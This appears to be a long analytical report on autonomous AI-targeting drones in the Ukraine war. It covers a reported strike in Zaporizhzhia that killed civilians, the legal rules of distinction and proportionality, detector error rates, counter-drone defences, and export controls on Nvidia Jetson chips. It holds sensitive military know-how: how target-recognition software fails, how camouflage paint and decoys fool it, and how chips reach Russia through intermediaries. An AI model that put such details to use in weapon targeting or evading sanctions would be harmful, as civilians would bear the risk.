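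The timing also supports the Ukrainian account. Meduza notes that Ukraine had found similar wreckage, with a camera and a computer but no antenna, before 6 July, and Beskrestnov had already made his warnings public by then, so Ukrainian officials did not invent the autonomous Molniya afterwards to explain the deaths.

### What nobody outside Ukraine has confirmed

The findings come from Ukrainian officers, officials and drone experts. Ukraine has reasons to present Russia's army as one that lets machines kill, and to press for tighter control of the chips. Officials showed the newspaper's reporters the largely intact wreckage of two Molniyas, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

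The firmest outside confirmation came from Nvidia, which agreed from the photographs that the boards were its Jetson Orin, though this was awkward for the company to admit. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* adds that the board carrying the chip was stamped "Made in China", and that Nvidia calls the modules consumer-grade products that it cannot track after sale. But Nvidia could identify only the board, and as with the 2025 Geran, that does not establish what the drone did.

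Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia chips the best proof yet that Russia is experimenting with AI, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The chips are good evidence of experiments, but the code is much stronger evidence for the narrower claim that software chose a target.

Accounts differ on which drone's computer the examiners read. Meduza writes that it was the one in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware mentions modules from the attack and from intact test drones, while Tu.no describes chips from drones that did not explode on impact. The fatal drone did explode, so in Tu.no's version the code came from another aircraft. The discrepancy matters because Russia was still testing, and testers often load different software versions on different drones.

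The accounts also differ about the images. Meduza describes pictures loaded onto the computer before the flight for navigation, while Tu.no describes images and mapping that the drone made on the way. A recording of the last seconds, showing the boxes the software drew and the score of each, would nearly settle what the drone was heading for, but reports of the investigation mention no such recording. The point of impact doesn't identify the target either, because nobody thinks the drone was aiming at the wall it hit.

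Gizmodo found that Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident, which is poor evidence either way. Outside analysts have commented without examining the parts. The Conflict Intelligence Team, which follows the war through open sources, judged from the newspaper's description that the strike "may be one of the first well-documented examples" of a drone finding its own target (*Sitrep for August 24-27, 2026*, 2026). The group considered this technically quite feasible for software that looks for a single narrow category of object.

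A neutral laboratory could test the claim by running the recovered software on aerial photos of petrol stations and checking whether its output controls the steering. The laboratory would need the original module and a record of who had handled it since July. Russia has tried to prevent such examinations. Beskrestnov found that an AI Molniya that Ukraine shot down soon after the strike had a separate circuit that detonates the charge when someone opens the top cover. That makes the missing encryption look odd, though a developer in a hurry might well booby-trap the cover and leave the files readable.

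### Was it the first?

Bondar described the strike as the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Those qualifications matter because Russia had already used a similar weapon against similar targets. In early May, Kharkiv's mayor, Ihor Terekhov, said Russia had attacked 11 of the city's petrol stations 15 times in a week with V2U drones that use AI to identify them (Gwara Media, 2026). Some of the drones fell near the stations without exploding. Ukrinform's *Strikes on gas stations in Kharkiv and Chuhuiv* reports that regional prosecutors also named the V2U in a preliminary finding, after strikes on stations in Kharkiv and nearby Chuhuiv injured a 36-year-old man.

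CSIS had written before the July strike that Russia kept using and changing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Casualties include the injured, so this does not contradict Bondar. Zaporizhzhia is the first case with this much evidence, but someone may have died in an earlier attack of this kind without anyone recovering a readable computer.

### What people chose and what the software chose

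According to the investigators, a person programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software looked for an object it had been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steered the drone towards it. Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the newspaper that "machines are making decisions to strike". If the investigators are right, that is too broad, because a person decided to strike the station and the software only selected which part of it to hit.

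Whether a person selected the target depends on whether the target was the station or the tank. A person picked the station, much as planners picked a building for a Tomahawk, but the software picked the tank and nobody confirmed the choice. The Conflict Intelligence Team calls this a higher level of automation than lock-on, because the operator gives only an area and a type of object. It also objects to talk of a "robot war", because the drone had not gone out to hunt and compare different targets, and one trained on petrol stations could not decide to attack a passing battle tank.

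The machine's choice matters more when it searches a larger area. On one forecourt it may have two or three tanks to choose from, and the choice hardly changes who is in danger. But the drone also had to find the forecourt by camera. If its position estimate drifted by 1 percent over a 25-kilometre flight, it would arrive 250 metres off, and in a city there may be another gas tank within that distance. A detector trained to recognise propane tanks cannot distinguish the tank the planner chose from another one.

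The choice of site was probably the main reason deaths were likely. A petrol station in a city has people on its forecourt, often more people in the next building, and fuel that can catch fire. A human pilot with the same orders would have flown an explosive charge into the same station, perhaps at the same tanks. If a drone with the same software had been sent to a fuel depot in an empty field, it would probably have killed nobody.

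The software still contributed to the crash by flying the drone into the building. A pilot with a clear picture might have flown around it, or turned away on seeing people below. If the software had already selected a tank behind the building, that selection may also have put the drone on its path into the wall. A successful strike on the propane tanks might have killed more people than the crash did, so the mistake may have changed who died without increasing the number of deaths.

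Onboard computing also let the drone get through jamming. Jamming brought down 31 percent of the FPV sorties that Jajcay's team flew. If a piloted Molniya were equally vulnerable, removing the radio link would let through about 45 percent more drones (100 instead of 69 out of every 100). Around a city with strong jammers, the gain could be much larger. This may be the software's biggest effect on people in Zaporizhzhia, since Russia can now attack places that jammers used to protect.

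### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine. They apply whatever the weapon, and the law of war has no separate rule for a target that software picks. Three of the rules matter most here.

The rule of distinction requires an attacker to aim only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object becomes a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would give a definite military advantage at the time. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, but one that regularly fuels army trucks may lose its protection.

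Nobody has published evidence about this particular station. ACLED, which tracks armed conflicts, judged in its *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) that drone attacks on stations in June seemed meant to cut civilians off from fuel, with no military purpose, partly because most of the strikes caused fires and few casualties. That is suggestive but not conclusive, because a burned station also denies fuel to soldiers. The attacker still needed a military reason to strike this station, and a propane tank is not one, because the legal test is how an object is used and a detector's label only describes what it looks like.

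Even if the station was a lawful target, proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker can expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The person who launches the drone has to make this judgement before launch. If a Molniya flies 25 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour, it arrives 15 minutes later, when different cars may be at the pumps. No report suggests that the software counted people or would have turned away from them. The planner would therefore have had to assume the forecourt was busy when weighing the attack.

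Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. A drone without a radio does worst on this rule because no one can see what its camera sees on the way in or call it off after launch.

A fair reply is that nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and armies fire shells lawfully. A drone's small charge may also do less damage than the alternatives. Three days before the strike, Russian guided bombs hit a company in Zaporizhzhia, and RBC-Ukraine reported one dead and 21 injured in that day's attack.

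But a shell goes where the gunner aimed it and arrives in a minute or two, so the scene has less time to change. The drone takes longer and adjusts its aim by a rule that nobody checks against the scene. A planner could reduce that problem by choosing isolated sites, limiting the area the software may search and attacking when few people are about. Whoever planned the morning attack on a city petrol station did none of these things, except perhaps limit the search area.

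In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now argued that the speed, scale and poor data of AI targeting may make all three principles impossible to respect properly. They were discussing large language models that generate lists of targets, a different technology from a small detector on a drone. Their worry about scale still applies to drones, because an army that no longer needs a pilot for each one can launch more of them at places no one is watching.

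### Who would answer for it

Russia as a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a soldier or a program steered the weapon. It cannot argue that the software made the decision, because its soldiers chose to launch the drone.

Criminal responsibility falls on individuals and depends on what they knew and intended. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects, or to launch one knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. A commander can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. In this case the natural suspects are whoever chose the petrol station and whoever ordered the launch. According to preliminary Ukrainian assessments reported by Euromaidan Press, the main user of the AI version is the 50th Varyag Unmanned Systems Brigade, alongside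 a unit called Rubicon. No one has published the name of anyone who ordered the 6 July strike.

Critics of autonomous weapons often warn of a responsibility gap when a machine does something no human intended. That gap is narrow here. If the station was an unlawful target, the crime lay in a person's decision to attack it, and it makes no difference that software picked the tank. The gap would be wider if an officer had sent the drone to a real military depot and the software had instead attacked a tank at a petrol station next door. The officer would not have intended that attack, the programmer would not have known about the depot, and a prosecutor would have to prove at least that someone knew the software was likely to make such mistakes.

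The lack of a radio link makes proof harder in either version. The Conflict Intelligence Team points out that because the drone sends nothing back, its commanders do not learn in real time whether it arrived or what it damaged. A commander could claim not to have known about the first strike, but not for long, because Ukrainian news sites reported the deaths the same day.

A trial at the International Criminal Court is possible in principle. Ukraine has been a member since January 2025, and in 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officers over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. Russia does not recognise the court and would not hand anyone over. Governments are also discussing new rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

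### Libya, 2020: a famous claim with less behind it

Many people believe the first drone to hunt people on its own did so in Libya. In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts reported on fighting there a year earlier, when the Tripoli government's forces, backed by Turkey, drove back Khalifa Haftar's army. The panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops "were hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones or by autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. It added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", according to the excerpt in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

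The wording is ambiguous. The "or" means that ordinary piloted drones may have done the hunting. "Programmed to" describes what the weapon could do, and a Kargu-2 can also fly under manual control. Al-Monitor (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis published at West Point, both noted that the panel did not specify whether anyone died. The manufacturer, STM, denied that its drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

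A researcher would struggle to check either side's story. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that an autonomous drone looks like any other from the ground, and that a manufacturer's claims about its AI are about as reliable as a denial from someone accused of using it.

| | Libya, March 2020 | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 |
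|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | A UN panel, not a party to the war | Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is a party |
| Victims | None identified | Three named civilians |
| Hardware | The panel names the type of drone | Reporters photographed modules in two other drones, and Nvidia identified them |
| Software | No published examination of a computer from the attack | Ukrainian examiners say they read it |
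| Sign that nobody was steering | A statement about programming | No antenna and no radio signals |
| Response | The maker denied it | Russia has not acknowledged the strike |

The UN panel was the more neutral source, but it published much less that anyone could check. The Molniya case also addresses part of UNIDIR's objection, because the version without a pilot visibly lacks the antenna. Zaporizhzhia is much better evidence than Libya that software selected the target of a deadly attack. The Libya case mainly shows that a UN body took the possibility seriously as early as 2021.

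### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Ukraine is also testing weapons that choose their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until the summer of 2026, told *The New York Times* in July that Ukrainian forces were testing them in Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014. He is not the Zaporizhzhia governor of the same surname. According to Meduza, no one had reported deaths from these attacks, and Gizmodo says the tests caused no civilian casualties.

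Fedorov's statement that the tests exist is credible because it concerns Ukraine's own forces and Russia can use it against them. The claim that there were no casualties is less reliable because few independent observers can work in occupied Crimea. If the drones fly without a link, as the AI Molniyas do, Ukraine's testers may not know whom they hit until satellite pictures or local reports arrive.

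The systems Fedorov described in Crimea go further than the automatic interceptors he presented in June. An operator of those interceptors watches the targets move, selects one and gives the order to engage, and the interceptor then flies itself to the Shahed. A Shahed in flight has nobody on board, and almost nothing civilian looks like one, whereas a truck on a Crimean road may be military or civilian. Ukraine has the same duty as Russia to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and it has not published what its software is set to recognize, how large an area it may search or what would stop an attack.

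## Weapons that missed: where onboard recognition fails and how defenders respond

Armies seldom publish results when a guided weapon fails, but journalists obtained figures from trials in which two German loitering munitions performed badly, and the makers replied in public. The weapons are the Virtus, from Stark, a Berlin start-up founded in 2024, and the HX-2, from Helsing, a Munich company that already supplies Ukraine. Both companies advertise onboard AI that recognises targets. Published hit rates for the two weapons range from zero to nearly 100 percent.

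### Four misses, then more than 90 percent

In October 2025 Stark took four Virtus drones to Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya, and launched two. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* cites a witness who said both missed "considerably". DroneXL's *Peter Thiel-backed Stark Defence fails all four strikes* (2025) reports that Stark missed on all four attempts across Haraka Storm and a trial with German forces. Helsing hit five targets at Haraka Storm and 17 at the German trial, according to Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)*.

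Stark said it relied on "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration", according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. Several competitors also defended Stark, though Resilience Media notes that one company's failure can hurt the others in such a young market. Nicholas Nelson, an investor in the field, said people should be "a lot less forgiving" of weapons that underperform.

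Four launches are a small sample, but four misses are still strong evidence against a high hit rate. A weapon that hits half the time would miss all four about once in 16 such four-launch tests, and one that hits 90 percent of the time would do so once in 10,000. Yet in December General Carsten Breuer, Germany's top soldier, said that the Virtus and the HX-2 had both achieved a hit probability above 90 percent in recent tests, UNITED24 Media reported. Either Stark fixed a serious fault in about two months or the later tests were easier. A quick fix is plausible, because at least one of the Kenyan drones had a battery fault, which has nothing to do with recognising targets. The Jerusalem Post reports that the drone caught fire on impact, while one of Resilience Media's sources said it burned in mid-air.

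### Five hit rates for one drone

The HX-2 has a longer record. A German defence ministry presentation from November 2025 described front-line tests by a Ukrainian regiment, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Kyiv Post. Militarnyi's *WELT* relays a count of combat hits from a Ukrainian document described by the newspaper *Die Welt*. Helsing (2026) answered Bloomberg with its own figure from military tests. Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade gave another figure to Ukrainian state media, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. In spring 2026, American and British troops flew the drone under jamming in Lithuania and hit 15 of 17 targets, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*.

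| Setting | Result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line tests in Ukraine, 2025 | 25% managed to launch | German ministry presentation |
| Combat in Ukraine | 5 hits in 14 (36%) | Ukrainian document |
| Combat in Ukraine, 59th Brigade | About 80% of launches hit | Soldiers, through state media |
| Exercise in Lithuania, 2026 | 15 hits in 17 (88%) | Press report on the exercise |
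| Military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya | Close to 100% | Helsing |

The drone's hit rate was 5 in 14 in Ukraine and 15 in 17 in Lithuania. If its true hit rate were the same in both places, a gap that wide would appear by luck only about once in 300 comparisons. Either the drone improved in between or the front is much harder than a training ground, and probably both.

Most of the reported causes lay outside the recognition software. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the failed launches on the catapult. *Die Welt* listed unstable video, a rigid touch control that forced pilots into risky manoeuvres, and a limited ability to find targets. Only the last concerns recognition. According to the ministry's presentation, the drones for Ukraine lacked the AI components for finding targets and for steering in the middle and final stages of flight. If that is right, the drones were flying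 without Helsing's software, so the early misses are not evidence about how well it works. Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and rejected many of the findings. The ministry said its management had neither reviewed nor approved the document.

A crew near Pokrovsk later did use the recognition software. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) reports that the software proposes a target, the pilot confirms it and the drone flies on by itself. On the day DW watched, the motor failed to start at the first attempt. Clouds then moved in, and the crew aborted the flight because the pilot could not navigate well. On its next mission the crew hit a truck. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. Its January statement was less cautious, saying that front-line tests had been successful and well documented.

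Germany's contracts reflect such doubts. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* reports that in February 2026 a parliamentary committee approved about €270 million each for 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtuses. The committee capped spending at €1 billion per maker and required a new vote for each further order. If the money buys only drones, an HX-2 costs about €63,000 and a Virtus about €123,000. At the HX-2's price, a hit costs about €176,000 if 36 percent of drones hit and €71,000 if 88 percent do.

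Two German attack drones, the HX-2 and the Virtus, have passed trials with live warheads. Each drone had to hit a target its testers had assigned, and its warhead had to work (CPM Defence Network, *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab*, 2026). An operator decides on every attack, but neither requirement tests whether the software would propose the right vehicle in traffic. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) calls the trials a step towards deliveries before the end of 2026. According to *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (Großwald, 2026), the army cannot buy the drones in series until they pass all their qualification tests, and firm orders so far cover only munitions for testing.

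### Puddles, trees and moving trucks

Ukrainian crews who bought cheap guidance modules complained about the software itself. The modules were first used on a large scale in March 2024, but interest had collapsed by June, according to Viktor Sakharchuk in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. Sakharchuk, who runs Twist Robotics, a Ukrainian company that makes such systems, blamed a newcomer that sold do-it-yourself kits without training. He said units set the kits up badly, saw them miss and stopped buying them. Sakharchuk has an interest in blaming a competitor, but his account is consistent with the price. Brave1's head of AI said a simple targeting system cost about $150 per drone, more than a third of the price of a $400 FPV drone. If the kits rarely worked, a unit could have spent that money on more drones.

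Bad kits explain only some of the failures. In the summer of 2025, a pilot from the 110th Mechanized Brigade still called the technology "raw" and said it struggled with a vehicle driving over uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said trees confused the software and it sometimes mistook puddles with a metallic shine for vehicles. He found it most useful when a target was already burning and easy to see. By September 2026, six of the seven makers in the defence ministry's trial could hit a moving vehicle, but there were no other vehicles on the range.

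Russia had similar trouble. In a video from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The institute found footage of Lancets striking artillery and rocket launchers, but none of them attacking camouflaged targets.

### How a detector gets it wrong

Distance causes the simplest errors, because a far-off truck covers only a few pixels. In the 1950s the US Army researcher John Johnson measured how much detail people needed to make out objects in blurred images. They needed about four times as much detail to recognise the type of object, such as a truck, as to notice that something was there, and more than six times as much to identify the model. By that rule, if a camera can only just show that something is there at 1 kilometre, a viewer could recognise it as a truck at about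 250 metres and identify the model at about 160. Software may perform differently from people, but it cannot use detail that the camera did not record.

Cover has a similar effect at short range. If only part of the cab and one wheel of a truck are visible under trees, and the training images showed mostly whole trucks, its detection score may fall below the threshold. A lower threshold would detect the truck but also produce more false detections like Volkov's puddles.

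Networks also do worse on scenes unlike the ones they trained on. COCO-O, a public test set from 2023, shows the same kinds of object as the COCO photographs, but in bad weather, drawings, cartoons and other unfamiliar forms. A standard detector trained on COCO lost more than half its score on it. Drones won't meet anything as unusual as a cartoon, so the size of that drop does not carry over to a battlefield, but fog, snow and unfamiliar viewing angles also reduce accuracy. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) traces this weakness, which engineers call brittleness, to models that rely on a few very specific features to recognise an object. In 2026 Russian units began painting trucks in black-and-white stripes, which training pictures are unlikely to include.

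The most dangerous errors occur when the software mislabels an object that the camera captures clearly. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that a network trained on military buses should not extend the label to school buses. Training on more pictures of both would help prevent that error, but not errors involving a civilian truck carrying shells, which looks the same as one carrying food, or a bus that soldiers use one week and schoolchildren the next. The commander near Pokrovsk told DW that the HX-2's software cannot detect whether a vehicle has already been destroyed.

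### Wrong one time in a hundred

Even a very good detector mostly flags the wrong objects if real targets are rare enough. Suppose a detector flags 99 percent of military vehicles and 1 percent of civilian ones. Over a city with 10,000 vehicles on the streets, 10 of them military, a drone using it would flag about 10 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, so about 91 percent of the flagged vehicles would be civilian.

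The result depends on the mix of traffic far more than on the detector:

| Military share of 10,000 vehicles | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 10% | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

In the last case, a drone that dived at the first vehicle it flagged would pass about 90 vehicles before attacking, and would hit a civilian one ten times in eleven. For nine in ten of its flags to be correct on those streets, a detector could mistake only about one in 9,000 civilian vehicles for a military one. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's argument that cheap weapons can tolerate software that is wrong 25 percent of the time looks much weaker when most vehicles are civilian. If one vehicle in ten were military, such software would flag 750 military vehicles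 and 2,250 civilian ones out of every 10,000 it saw.

Planners can improve the odds of hitting a military target by choosing where a drone searches. On a forest track behind the front, nearly every vehicle may be military, so a mediocre detector would do little harm to civilians. Ukraine's campaign against Russian supplies is a harder case because, according to RFE/RL, it has destroyed trucks on roads that civilians also use. A spokesman for Brave1 told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

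That safeguard works only if the operator rejects the wrong suggestions. In the city example, the operator would have to reject ten vehicles for every one approved. An army could record how often its operators reject suggestions, and a rate close to zero over mixed traffic would be a strong sign that they were not really checking.

### When the radio goes quiet

Jamming was still the main defence in 2025. In *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps reported stopping up to 95 percent of enemy drones by jamming, with equipment ranging from anti-drone rifles to fixed stations. That is a best result, not the usual one, and Jajcay's team, whose own drones were being jammed, lost 31 percent of its sorties to it. But both figures are for drones that depended on a radio link.

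A drone that locks on before it reaches the jammer, or never uses a radio, avoids most jamming. Fibre-optic drones do too, so jammers were becoming less effective before onboard vision spread. An autonomous drone also gives radio-based detectors, including many that police and airports use, nothing to pick up. *Kremlin Employing AI-Controlled Attack, Recce Drones Over Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports this problem with Russia's AI Molniyas. dev.ua's *Artificial intelligence in FPV drones will make traditional electronic warfare useless* reports that Ukraine's military now wants developers to concentrate on detecting launches early.

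Radar and microphones can still find a drone that sends no radio signals. Ukraine already tracks Shahed-type drones by their engine noise, but electric motors are quieter, and a small foam aircraft flying low returns a weak radar echo among those from trees and birds. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 3 kilometres in 108 seconds. If a microphone picks it up at that distance, the sound takes 9 seconds to arrive. This leaves about 100 seconds, enough to get people off a petrol station forecourt if an alarm sounds at once.

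Nets and guns work against any small drone, whether a person or software is steering it. Nets are cheap and protect fixed places such as a road or a gun position, but nobody can cover a city with them. A shotgun has a range of about 50 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses in under two seconds.

Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) argues that the best defence is to destroy the reconnaissance drones that find targets for other weapons. It explains that cheap loitering munitions usually cannot find their own targets because their cameras are too crude and their flights too short. The argument is strong for trucks and guns, which move, but weaker for petrol stations, which an attacker can find on a map. It will also weaken as cheap drones get better at searching.

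### Drones against drones

Interceptor drones chase an attacking drone and ram it or explode beside it. They first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June 2026, near Zaporizhzhia, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). The article identifies the interceptors as General Cherry's AIR and Bullet, and quotes soldiers who found the Molniyas hard to detect. It doesn't report how many Molniyas were shot down or how many interceptors missed, so it shows that interception is possible but not how often it succeeds.

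Ukraine has made interceptors a regular part of its air defence. Colonel Pavlo Yelizarov, a former television producer who founded one of the country's most effective strike drone units, is building up the Air Force's drone arm against Shaheds, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Given the choice of a drone or a tank* (2026). Larger companies are also entering the field. Airbus (2026) is developing Bird of Prey, a reusable interceptor meant to destroy several attack drones per flight with small fragmentation warheads. The company promises a "comparably low cost per kill" and plans more flights with live warheads.

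Whether an interceptor is worth its price depends on what it shoots down. If one costs $2,000 and hits a third of the time, each kill costs $6,000. That is about a sixth of the price of a $35,000 Geran, while a Patriot missile, at roughly $4 million, costs as much as more than 110 Gerans. But $6,000 is also what RFE/RL reports a single Hornet costs, and it is 15 times the price of an FPV drone. Saving a truck or a life can justify the expense, but an army that tried to shoot down every FPV drone this way would run out of money long before the attacker did.

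Onboard vision helps the defender scale up because, as Euromaidan Press points out, launching 700 autonomous interceptors is far easier than finding 700 pilots. False matches are also less likely in the air than on a street, since little else there looks like a Shahed. But Euromaidan Press suggests that Russia could adapt by changing its drones' flight patterns or programming them to swerve, which would make what the interceptors' software had learned less useful.

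### Whether decoys still work

Decoys have drawn fire from both drones and other weapons. Trench Art's *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine* (2026) describes a Russian drone striking a dummy F-16 at an air base about 200 kilometres behind the front in January 2026. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* describes a Russian video of a strike on a dummy Ukrainian rocket launcher. Russia also uses decoys. In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reported that Russian troops leave dummy launchers in plain view near well-hidden real ones, so that drone crews looking for the source of artillery fire find the dummy first. Ukraine's 42nd Brigade recognised the decoy described in that report.

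These stories are a biased sample, because the side that owned the decoy has an incentive to publicise a strike on it, while decoys that crews recognised and ignored go unreported. The dummy F-16 case is also evidence more about people than about software, because the drone was sending video back.

The sharpest disagreement is over the stripes painted on Russian trucks. Todd Humphreys, who works on machine vision at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint may be more effective than many people realise, but only for a while. The developers would have to retrain the detector on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern. Photographs already show a truck with swirls instead of stripes. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in June that his crews would hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos" regardless,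 according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*.

Both men can be right, because they are talking about different steps. Paint may stop software from labelling a truck, but a person watching the video still sees a truck. With the Hornet, whose attack RFE/RL describes as "choose-and-forget", a person selects the object. The paint could matter much more against a drone that nobody is watching. It could also backfire if developers respond by training the software to accept a wider range of vehicles, because more civilian trucks would match.

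*False Targets, Real Survivability*, a Modern War Institute article about the US Army, argues that cheap decoys remain useful against better sensors. Even a well-equipped enemy has limited computing power and too few people to study every picture, so a mediocre decoy still takes up its time. With one real launcher and three convincing dummies, an attacker with a single drone hits the real one a quarter of the time. Dummies helped the defender more when the attacker had to use a million-dollar missile on each guess. Hitting all four targets with Hornet drones would cost about $24,000 if every drone got through, so the dummies now do more to give the launcher time to move than to use up the enemy's weapons.

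## Controlling the chips: the United States and the Jetson

Ukrainian specialists have reported Nvidia's Jetson Orin boards in several Russian weapons, among them the V2U, the Geran-2, the Molniya and the S-71 cruise missile. American law already prohibits sending such a board to Russia without a licence, but it doesn't prohibit selling one to an electronics company in most other countries, and resellers pass the boards on. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, people in Washington began to ask whether the United States should restrict those sales too.

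### Why a Jetson falls below the limit

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US export controls on civilian technology. Since 2022 it has restricted the fastest AI chips, mainly to slow China's development of advanced AI. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Including the number of bits makes chips comparable, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

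Under the thresholds BIS set in October 2023, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, Russia and dozens of other countries. A data-centre chip can need one at 1,600 or more if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. That lower limit does not apply to chips designed and sold for other uses, such as robots.

BIS counts the speed without skipped zeros, which for the Orin Nano Super is 33 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 17 trillion at 16 bits:

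33 × 8 = 264

17 × 16 = 272

The higher result counts, so the board's score is about one eighteenth of the limit. The other scores below come from the same calculation. Those for the two AGX boards are based on the assumption that half of the advertised speed depends on skipping zeros, as it does on the Orin Nano Super.

| Product | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|
| Jetson Nano (2019) | 8 |
| Hailo-8, the Israeli add-on chip | 210 |
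| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 270 |
| AI chip in a laptop that meets Microsoft's "Copilot+" standard | 320 or more |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 1,100 |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 4,100 |
| Licence threshold | 4,800 |
| Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip | 15,800 |

BIS left this gap deliberately because it wanted to limit the training of large AI models, which takes thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed. On paper, 58 Orin Nano Supers match one H200 for about $23,000, but the connections between them are far too slow for that training. A drone needs one board and a small, already trained detector, so a limit based on speed barely distinguishes chips that are useful in a weapon from chips that aren't.

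Speed limits have also proved easy to design around. The 2023 rule covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold mostly to gamers, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a slightly slower version that scored just under the limit of 4,800.

Washington has since loosened the rule for much faster chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports mixed signals, with new licensing in January reopening a path for selling the H200 to China while Congress showed more interest in restricting remote access to advanced chips. It would be odd to license the H200 for China and refuse a board with a sixtieth of its speed, unless the control was no longer meant to slow AI development but to keep parts out of weapons.

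### A ban that already exists

Since February 2022, exporters have needed a US licence to send Russia practically any computer hardware, including a Jetson, regardless of its speed. BIS refuses nearly all applications. A company in a third country also breaks US law if it ships an American board on to Russia without a licence, though US investigators have little power to search its offices or question its staff.

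YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) quotes Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's commissioner for sanctions policy, as saying that American and European parts usually reach Russia through "a chain of three or four intermediaries". The maker sells the parts to a distributor, which sells them to a trading company that looks like any other electronics buyer, which sells them on again. The maker may have sold the parts legally, and it is several companies removed from the sale that sends them into Russia.

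Nvidia can also lose track of a Jetson once it is built into another product. Nvidia sells modules to companies that build them into their own computers, like the Chinese Leetop unit reported in the V2U. The Chinese company can buy the module legally, but sending the finished computer to Russia is an offence.

Chips can reach Russian drones within about five months of being made. On 12 August 2026 Ukraine shot down a Geran-4 whose parts included timing chips with an American maker's markings and date codes as late as March 2026. Ukraine's military intelligence listed date codes on 12 of the drone's parts, and seven were from 2026. These were ordinary components, not Jetsons. The evidence comes from a party to the war, but the makers can easily check date codes. STMicroelectronics and Vishay, which made two of the other parts, described their compliance policies in reply but did not explain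 how the parts reached the drone.

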